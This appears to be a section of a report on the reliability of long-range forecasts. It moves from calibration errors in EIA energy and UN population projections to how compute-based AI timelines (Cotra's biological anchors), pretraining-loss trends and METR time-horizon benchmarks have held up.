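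If the central figure is 100, the range is 95 to 105 and the outcome is 120, then $x = 4$.

He then supposed that errors do follow a normal distribution but that its true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by a factor $t$, which varies from forecast to forecast. Some forecasters give nearly the right width, and others give a range several times too narrow. He gave $t$ the distribution

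$$f(t) = \frac{1}{u}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-(t-1)^2/2u^2}, \qquad t \ge 1,$$

which has a single parameter, $u$. If $u$ is close to zero, nearly all stated ranges have the right width and the errors follow the normal distribution. A larger $u$ means more overconfidence. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives a distribution whose tails shrink much more slowly than those of a bell curve. For $u$ of at least 1 and errors of at least three units, the probability of an error larger than $k$ in either direction is approximately

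$$P(|x| > k) \approx e^{-k/(0.7u + 0.6)}.$$

Shlyakhter found that $u$ was about 1 for laboratory measurements in physics, about 3 for population projections and about 3.4 for energy projections. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Error larger than | Normal distribution | Physics ($u$ = 1) | Population ($u$ = 3) | Energy ($u$ = 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 half-ranges | 0.3% | 10% | 33% | 37% |
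| 4 half-ranges | 0.006% | 5% | 23% | 26% |
| 6 half-ranges | 0.0000002% | 1% | 11% | 13% |

Under the fitted distribution, about one energy projection in four misses by more than four half-ranges, compared with about one in 16,000 under a normal distribution. An interval would have to extend eight or nine half-ranges on each side of the central figure to contain 95% of outcomes, rather than the two that would be enough if errors were normally distributed.

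The population figures come from the UN's 1973 projections for 1985, and the energy figures from EIA projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Relative to the published ranges, the three sets of energy projections had almost the same distribution of errors. EIA's 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate because 1990 was closer, but EIA had also given them narrower ranges, so it was just as overconfident.

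These numbers depend on reading the published ranges as 68% intervals, though neither agency said they were. If EIA meant its range to contain only a third of outcomes, it was less overconfident than the table suggests. But Shlyakhter left out errors of ten half-ranges or more from the population data, which makes the tails look thinner than they were. The exact value of $u$ is therefore doubtful, but no plausible reading of the ranges would explain the difference between one in four and one in 16,000.

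### Building an interval from past errors

Instead of correcting an agency's stated range, a forecaster can ignore it and build an empirical prediction interval from the agency's record. The statisticians W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the method in 1971. For a new ten-year projection, the steps are:

1. Collect the agency's old ten-year projections of the same quantity and the values that actually occurred.
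2. Calculate each error as a fraction, $e = \text{projected}/\text{actual} - 1$. For prices, use the logarithm of projected divided by actual.
3. Decide whether to keep the bias. If past bias is a poor guide to future bias, as it was for most of EIA's projections, centre the errors on zero.
4. Either use the past errors as they are or fit a normal distribution to them. An 80% interval takes in the middle 80% of the errors, which for a normal distribution means 1.28 standard deviations on each side.
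5. Turn the two limits into values around the new projection, using $\text{actual} = \text{projected}/(1+e)$.
6. Repeat with the errors for other lead times, since the interval should normally widen further ahead.

Kaack and colleagues published the standard deviations needed for this calculation, based on EIA's outlooks from 1982 to 2016. The table shows some of them, along with the 80% interval around a projection of 100. Lead times start from the latest year of data, and the standard deviations for prices are of the logarithm.

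| Quantity | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 80% interval at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 91 to 111 |
| Total energy use | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.098 | 89 to 114 |
| Coal use | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 80 to 132 |
| Natural gas price | 0.353 | 0.608 | 0.794 | 36 to 277 |
| Oil price | 0.357 | 0.577 | 0.965 | 29 to 344 |

A ten-year projection of total energy use is still useful for planning, but a ten-year projection of the oil price is of little use to a company because its 80% interval runs from less than a third of the projected price to more than three times that price. The central projections alone don't show this difference, since they look equally precise.

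The same approach has improved fertility forecasts. Duerst, Schöley and colleagues, in *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors*, ran a forecasting model on old data from Finland, Sweden and Norway as though later births were unknown. They used the errors to adjust the model's intervals, then tested the adjusted intervals on the same countries and Denmark. The original 95% intervals contained 73% of outcomes, and the adjusted ones contained 91%. For 80% intervals, coverage rose from 47% to 75%.

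The adjusted intervals were narrower on average, by about a seventh at the 95% level. The original intervals had been much too narrow in the first years and had then widened too quickly, so the researchers could improve coverage without widening the intervals for every year. Their test was not fully independent, because they had also used some of the test years for the adjustment. Still, rerunning a model on old data is useful when a forecaster has no long record of published forecasts.

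### The test against EIA's scenarios

Kaack and colleagues tested the method on EIA's projections. They measured past errors using data from 1985 to 2002, then built intervals around the projections in the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They excluded the 2009 edition because EIA had revised its reference case without revising the scenarios, and scored the remaining 11 editions on outcomes up to 2015.

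They used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole distribution with a single outcome. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$, and the outcome turns out to be $y$, the score is

$$\int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the second term is 0 below $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards. A forecast that puts most of its probability close to the outcome scores near zero. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

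A normal distribution centred on EIA's projection, with the standard deviation of EIA's past errors, scored significantly better than the published scenarios for all 18 quantities and was the best of the four methods tested for nine of them. Using the past errors without centring them was best for only two quantities and significantly better than the scenarios for six, because EIA's old biases had often disappeared or reversed.

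The scenarios were a weak benchmark, since they contained only 14% of outcomes. The researchers therefore also tested a more generous interpretation, treating the scenario furthest from the reference case as one standard deviation of a normal distribution. The best of the four methods was still significantly better than the scenarios for 17 of the 18 quantities, all except petroleum consumption.

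This success for the normal distribution need not contradict Shlyakhter's work, because the two tests used different standard deviations. Shlyakhter calculated the standard deviation from forecasters' published ranges, which were far too narrow, while Kaack and colleagues calculated it from forecasters' actual errors, including the large ones. An outcome four half-ranges from EIA's central projection may be only one standard deviation away on this wider scale.

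The continuous ranked probability score also depends mostly on where the bulk of the distribution lies, so it is a weak test of whether a 1-in-100 error happens once in 100 times. With 11 or fewer editions at each lead time, no score could have tested that well. Kaack and colleagues themselves warned that a normal distribution might understate the chance of extreme errors, and they found that errors in total energy use, petroleum use and coal use departed from one at some lead times. But the raw record gives no probability to errors larger than the largest so far, which a normal distribution at least allows for.

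So ranges based on past errors were better than the scenario ranges. The test only ranked the methods against each other, so it does not show that 80% of outcomes would fall inside the 80% intervals.

### When past errors are a poor guide

The main objection to empirical prediction intervals is that the next decade may be harder or easier to forecast than the last. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found evidence of such a change in American energy. They examined EIA's projections of 17 quantities for the years 1985 to 2014 and called an error extreme if it was in the top or bottom 2.5% for its quantity and lead-time group. For ten of the quantities, every extreme overestimate was for a year between 2005 and 2014. For 15 of the 17, extreme errors of either kind were more frequent in that decade than in the previous one.

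Some of this could be chance, because one recession can cause errors in many quantities at once. The researchers simulated records in which extreme errors were equally likely in every year but correlated between quantities, as in EIA's actual projections. An increase for 15 quantities occurred in fewer than 5% of the simulations, and a result as lopsided as the one for overestimates in fewer than 0.5%. Errors are also correlated from year to year, and allowing for that could raise the 5% figure, but the result for overestimates is much harder to attribute to chance.

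The energy system also seemed to become more volatile after 2004. Of the 34 largest annual rises and falls in these quantities since 1949, 18 came before 1975, seven between 1975 and 2004, and nine between 2005 and 2014. The difference between the last two periods could easily be chance. The calm period from 1975 to 2004 may have been the exception, and it supplied most of the errors that an analyst in the early 2000s could have used.

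By 2003, EIA's projections of total energy use 10 to 13 years ahead had missed by an average of 3% to 4%. An analyst could have roughly estimated the range of future errors by assuming that they follow a normal distribution around zero. With an average miss of 4%, the standard deviation would be 5%, and an 80% interval would cover errors of up to 6.4% in either direction. EIA's 2003 projection for 2013 turned out to be 21.7% too high, which is more than four standard deviations. The analyst would have put the chance of an error that large at less than 1 in 50,000.

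The interval then widened as the bad projections entered the record. By 2016, the standard deviation at ten years had roughly doubled, to 9.8%. But EIA's projections had already become more accurate by then, and the one from 2009 was only 3.2% too high after ten years. An interval built from past errors can lag behind events, as a fertility assumption can. It is too narrow when a calm period ends and may be too wide once forecasters have adjusted.

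A longer record would help, but few agencies have one. The National Research Council noted that the UN's projections covered lead times of only up to about 45 years, and that successive errors were too similar to count as separate evidence. It suggested extending the record with simple forecasts that could have been made in earlier decades, such as assuming constant growth. This might work for countries, but for the world total such forecasts have about nine times as much error as the official ones, so the resulting interval would be too wide to be useful.

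A forecaster who mixes errors from calm and turbulent decades still can't tell which kind of decade comes next. If the past errors come mostly from calm years, the interval should be wider than they suggest, and a normal distribution will probably put its outer limits too close to the centre. The forecaster has to judge how much wider to make the interval, because the record contains few breaks in trend from which to estimate it.

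## How well have timelines based on computing power held up?

The best-known attempt to predict when advanced AI will arrive from computing power is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's median date was about 2050. The paper is now six years old, so its projected inputs can be compared with what happened about five years later. Her projections for spending and hardware were roughly right, but her projection for algorithmic progress was far too low. With the growth rates measured since then, the same method gives a date around 2030.

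### The method

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, summarised the calculation in 2022. Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford in each later year:

$$E(t) = S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t)$$

Here $S$ is the money spent on the largest training run, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $A$ is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. If $A$ is 4, a developer needs a quarter of the operations that the same result took in 2020. Multiplying $S$ by $H$ gives training compute, and multiplying that by $A$ gives effective compute, $E(t)$. The projected date is the first year in which $E(t)$ reaches the requirement, $R$.

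Because the three factors multiply, their doublings add up. From 2025 onward, Cotra assumed that spending would double every 2 years, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2 to 3 years. Taking 2.5 years for the last of these gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2.5} + \tfrac{1}{2.5} = 1.3 \text{ doublings a year},$$

or growth of about 2.5 times a year.

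The blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from Astral Codex Ten, puts the training compute of GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, at about $10^{23}$ operations, and the growth Cotra expected in the early 2020s at 3.6 times a year. Five years of that growth gives $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2025. If the requirement is $3 \times 10^{34}$, one of her central estimates, the 2025 figure is too small by a factor of about 500 million, or 29 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, closing that gap takes 22 years, until 2047.

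This example leaves out her spending cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP and uses a single requirement where she used a wide distribution. Her full calculation gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

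In 2025 John Crox compared a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of AI companies' plans. Astral Codex Ten reports the results. The expected growth in training compute below follows from the other two expected figures.

| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
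| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and operations per dollar were both close, which is impressive given how extravagant the data-centre construction since 2020 would have seemed at the time. Much of the remaining gap in training compute came from longer training runs, which she left out. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total shortfall, measured in doublings.

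Over five years, the expected growth of 3.6 times a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 600, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000. The projected level was therefore more than 99% too low. The projected date was about four years late, because at the expected rate developers would have needed a little over nine years to get as far as they did in five.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study. Hernandez and Brown had found that between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody had yet built. Her adjustment caused roughly a third of the error, and the study's estimate caused the rest. Matching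 AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where the simple gains are gone, and hard ones.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. That was understandable in 2020, because compute looked like the factor that mattered. Epoch AI's summary contrasts a ten-billion-fold rise in training compute since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012.

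Some extrapolations of compute have also been too high. *AI and Compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Over five years, that trend gives growth of about 200,000 times, compared with 600 times at a rate of 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI found that the 2018 trend was too steep and was probably already breaking down when OpenAI published it. A user who had corrected for the direction of the last error would have made the next one larger, as with EIA's projections of electricity sales.

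The date in the worked example depends heavily on whether fast growth continues. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2025 and then slowed to the rate Cotra assumed, the date moves from 2047 to 2041. If it keeps growing at the faster rate, the date moves to 2031. Progress that has already happened therefore accounts for only 6 years of the 16-year shift. The other 10 depend on the fast growth lasting, the kind of assumption that made the energy forecasts of 1972 wrong. Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put Epoch AI's numbers into the later version of the model.

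*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates to compare with the figure of 3 times a year for algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3 times. The three estimates are weaker confirmation than they seem, since one is a guess and another comes from the prices of open models after dividing out cheaper hardware. The choice among them hardly matters here, because going from 2.8 to 4 moves the date in the example by about a year and a half.

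Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This larger figure measures the cost of using AI, which depends partly on hardware prices, so entering 13 for algorithmic progress in Cotra's formula would count hardware prices twice.

A deeper problem with the formula is that $A$ may depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves only about 10% of the compute in a small run but three-quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. If many improvements work this way, the gains of 2020 to 2025 came partly from growth in training compute, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure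 their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He also wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### The assumed requirement

A forecaster can extrapolate spending and prices from past trends, but not how much compute a transformative model needs. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six estimates of how much computing had gone into "training" it.

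Two of the anchors count operations directly. The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computing nervous systems have done since the first neurons. It assumes that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

The other four start from a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and ask how much training data it needs:

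$$R = F \times n \times h$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model does while processing as much data as a person takes in during one second. The number of training examples, $n$, depends on how many adjustable parameters the model has. $h$ is how many seconds of experience it takes to learn whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is very short for predicting the next word, but may be years for running a company. Cotra called $h$ the "effective horizon length", which is different from METR's time horizon. For a model built like today's neural networks, she used ranges for $h$ of one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor instead assumes a large $h$ and a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

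The table gives each anchor's weight, its central estimate, and the year effective compute reaches that estimate under two growth assumptions. The first date uses Cotra's growth rates, as in the worked example, and the second assumes 10.7-fold growth every year.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations | Cotra's growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 2031 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short feedback | 15% | $10^{32}$ | 2041 | 2029 |
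| Genome | 10% | $10^{33}$ | 2043 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2047 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long feedback | 20% | $10^{37}$ | 2054 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2064 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yet with growth of 10.7 times a year, each extra factor of ten adds only about a year. At Cotra's slower rate, it adds two and a half years, which spreads the anchors over more than three decades.

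The lifetime anchor row can already be roughly checked. On these figures, effective compute passed the anchor around 2025, and AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This counts against the anchor, but not decisively, because Cotra projected when a model would become affordable, and developers still need time to build and deploy it. Cotra gave this anchor a low weight anyway, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The bigger tests will come between 2029 and 2034 if growth holds up.

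Astral Codex Ten argues that the strange anchors hardly affected the result, because the high and low ones cancel and keeping only a human-sized brain with feedback over hours or days gives almost the same date. This is reassuring about the arithmetic but provides little evidence for the brain comparison itself, which could be off by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

Holden Karnofsky made a more modest case for the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that it is useful even if most of the criticisms are right, because it limits the plausible dates without picking one. The evolution anchor does look like a generous upper limit on the computing power required. But it limits the date only if growth continues, and its date moves by 27 years between the two columns.

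Cotra's range was probably too narrow for a related reason. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had used single values instead of distributions for the fall in computing prices and the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The French population forecast had likewise used a single value for its starting population. Cotra had assigned great uncertainty to the requirement but almost none to the growth rates, which were the source of the error.

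### How the median moved

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036.

Her main reasons concerned the requirement. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought it might be enough to automate most AI research, since those systems could then help build the rest. Programming and running small experiments also give quick feedback, so developers might train such a model with small values of $h$. She also no longer thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had seemed to need long training tasks. Research showing that models of a given size need more training data than she had assumed raised her estimate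 of the requirement, but by less than the other changes lowered it.

So she brought the date forward by ten years largely without correcting the input that turned out to be most wrong. She later gave even odds of reaching a weaker milestone than transformative AI by about 2031 or 2032. Tom Davidson's version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, had meanwhile moved the original median from 2053 to 2043.

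All these revisions went in the same direction. A forecaster who fully accounted for the evidence would expect to be surprised about equally often in either direction, so this pattern suggests that forecasters adjusted slowly, as with the UN's fertility assumptions. But the revisions share much of the same evidence and partly reflect a less demanding definition of the milestone, so forecasters can't infer from them how far to move the next date.

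### What compute buys

More effective compute matters only if it produces better models. The most direct measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, also known as log-perplexity. For each token in a text the model has not seen, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the correct one, and then average the negative logarithms:

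$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability the model gives to the right token.

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed loss as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

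OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, who now works at METR, fitted a trend to these figures with Denain and Cunningham, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

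Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. They relate loss to compute $C$ by a formula such as

$$L = L_\infty + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. With a gap of 0.40 shrinking by 10% a year, loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and only 0.026 in the fifth.

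For loss to fall seven times as fast under this formula, effective compute would have to double at least seven times as often. If it had been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year before, it would now have to grow by a factor of more than ten million a year, which is not believable. Either OpenAI found training methods that changed the scaling law, or its pretraining had hardly been growing before 2026.

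gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the second explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The data fit this account. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The blog also mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and that the test sample is small, so part of the shape may come from measurement.

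The extrapolation depends heavily on which explanation is right. Falling from a loss of 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. If 2026 was mainly a year of catching up, the average since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide, and at that rate the drop would take a little over a year. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would favour the faster rate.

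Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same general point for Anthropic while sharing the company's loss curve. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke from its trend but two broader indexes of capability did not. To explain the gap between loss and capability, METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but this is still a hypothesis (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

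OpenAI's record therefore shows that pretraining is still improving quickly. It doesn't yet show how much a given amount of compute lowers loss, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, and anyone who uses Cotra's method to forecast AI timelines should want the same.

### What could bend the trend

Money is the clearest limit. If training compute grows 3.6 times a year and operations per dollar grow 1.3 times, as Cotra assumed, the cost of the largest run has to grow about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $300 billion within six years, or sooner if the first run cost more. That is roughly 1% of American GDP, which is Cotra's cap. Investors may pay for this if revenue keeps up, but spending on training can't grow faster than the economy for long.

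Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose a developer starts with a one-gigawatt campus, and chips do 1.4 times as much computing per unit of electricity each year. Sustaining this growth without longer training runs would take about 110 gigawatts after five years, nearly a quarter of average American electricity use today. Data centres already face delays in getting connected, as the pause in Texas showed, and local opposition can add to them. Companies can respond by building elsewhere, generating their own power or spreading a training run over several sites. These responses make a sudden stop unlikely, but they wouldn't sustain this growth into the 2030s.

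Chips depend on a small number of factories that cost billions of dollars each and take years to build, so governments can control chips much more easily than they can control ideas about algorithms. Cotra did not try to model regulation or other outside events.

The best reply is that developers may not need much more growth in spending. If spending on the largest training run stopped growing at the start of 2027, but hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year. In the worked example, the date would move only from 2031 to 2034. AI that speeds up research could shorten that delay.

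But researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Some of those experiments are large, and many gains may appear only at scales nobody has tried before. If the freeze also slowed algorithmic progress to the 1.3 times a year that Cotra originally assumed, the date would be 2045. That is 11 years later than with the spending freeze alone, and a much longer delay than the freeze causes by itself. So the most important question about limits on capital, chips and power is how much of the past gain in algorithms came from growing compute, and the public data aren't enough to tell.

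Developers could also slow down deliberately. Pachocki proposed that they agree on limits to pretraining loss and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Models would still improve through reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among openly released models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

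## How well have timelines based on benchmarks held up?

Benchmarks measure what models can do, so a forecaster who extrapolates from them doesn't have to guess how much compute advanced AI needs. Since 2021, models have mostly improved faster on benchmarks than forecasters expected, though some prominent forecasts for 2025 were too high. It is harder to decide which benchmark result would mean that advanced AI has arrived.

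### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known benchmark trend, METR's time horizon. METR first hires professionals and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.

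Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, and METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to match the model's results as closely as possible. When $t$ equals $h$, the success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives 80% success on tasks of 1.2 hours and 20% on tasks of 120 hours. The 120-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite took longer than 30 hours.

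Finally, METR plots the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date and draws a straight line through the points for the best models of their time. The slope gives the doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage tasks of a few seconds at most.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, would take 7.4 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 52 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. METR's fitted line ran somewhat below the newest models and reached one month in 2030. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR, considers the slope and this date more important than the horizon of any particular model.

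### Faster growth and noisier measurements

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates. It had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. The new tasks changed the trend:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

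METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although METR was mostly measuring the same models. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The UN's revisions to its estimates of past populations had a similar effect on its projections, but the revisions were far smaller in percentage terms.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

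A shortage of long tasks caused more uncertainty than this mistake did. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis greatly affect the horizon estimates. METR's statistician tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the success curve, and reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them about optimising machine-learning code.

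Succeeding at more tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. If it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve would have been steeper, and its 50% horizon would have been nine hours instead of 12.

The estimated human times are noisy too. Four in five of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the time people actually needed. The tasks with the longest estimates therefore probably include many that METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. The statistician's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

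Most of these problems affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large equals 1.2 doublings and would move a projected date by four to eight months, depending on the doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, a possibility that has not been tested.

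*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's latest results, which use a new set of tasks, some much longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

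This makes it possible to check the seven-month trend, which projected that the time horizon would double three times, from one hour in February 2025 to eight hours in November 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, that projection was 80% too low. The trend would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028, so its date was 16 months too late on a forecast only 21 months ahead. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027.

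These figures are less precise than they look, because METR estimated most of the human times in the new set instead of measuring them. But even if the true horizon were only 20 hours, the seven-month trend would have been much too slow.

### Steady or accelerating growth?

If growth is accelerating, the doubling time gets shorter, and models will be able to do long tasks much sooner than METR's straight line implies. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

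Later data are less decisive. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of growth to the version 1.1 results. All four fit about equally well, but they give very different dates for a 50% success rate:

| Shape of growth | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | Sep 2028 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
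| Power law | Jan 2028 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never | – |

Each interval is calculated on the assumption that its own shape is right. Someone who doesn't know which shape is right needs a range that covers all of them, including the possibility that models never reach that level.

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would favour constant growth or slight acceleration. The post's author then added the older models and still found that the curves fit about equally well, but the longer record had a kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve matched well.

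That kink suggests another explanation, which is that growth was steady, sped up once and has been steady since. In the terms used for energy, this would be a structural break. The timing fits, because AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning around then. The latest results also fit, since continued acceleration should have shortened the doubling time during 2026, but METR's figure rose from 89 days in January (for models since 2024) to about 110 days in November. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only weak evidence against further acceleration.

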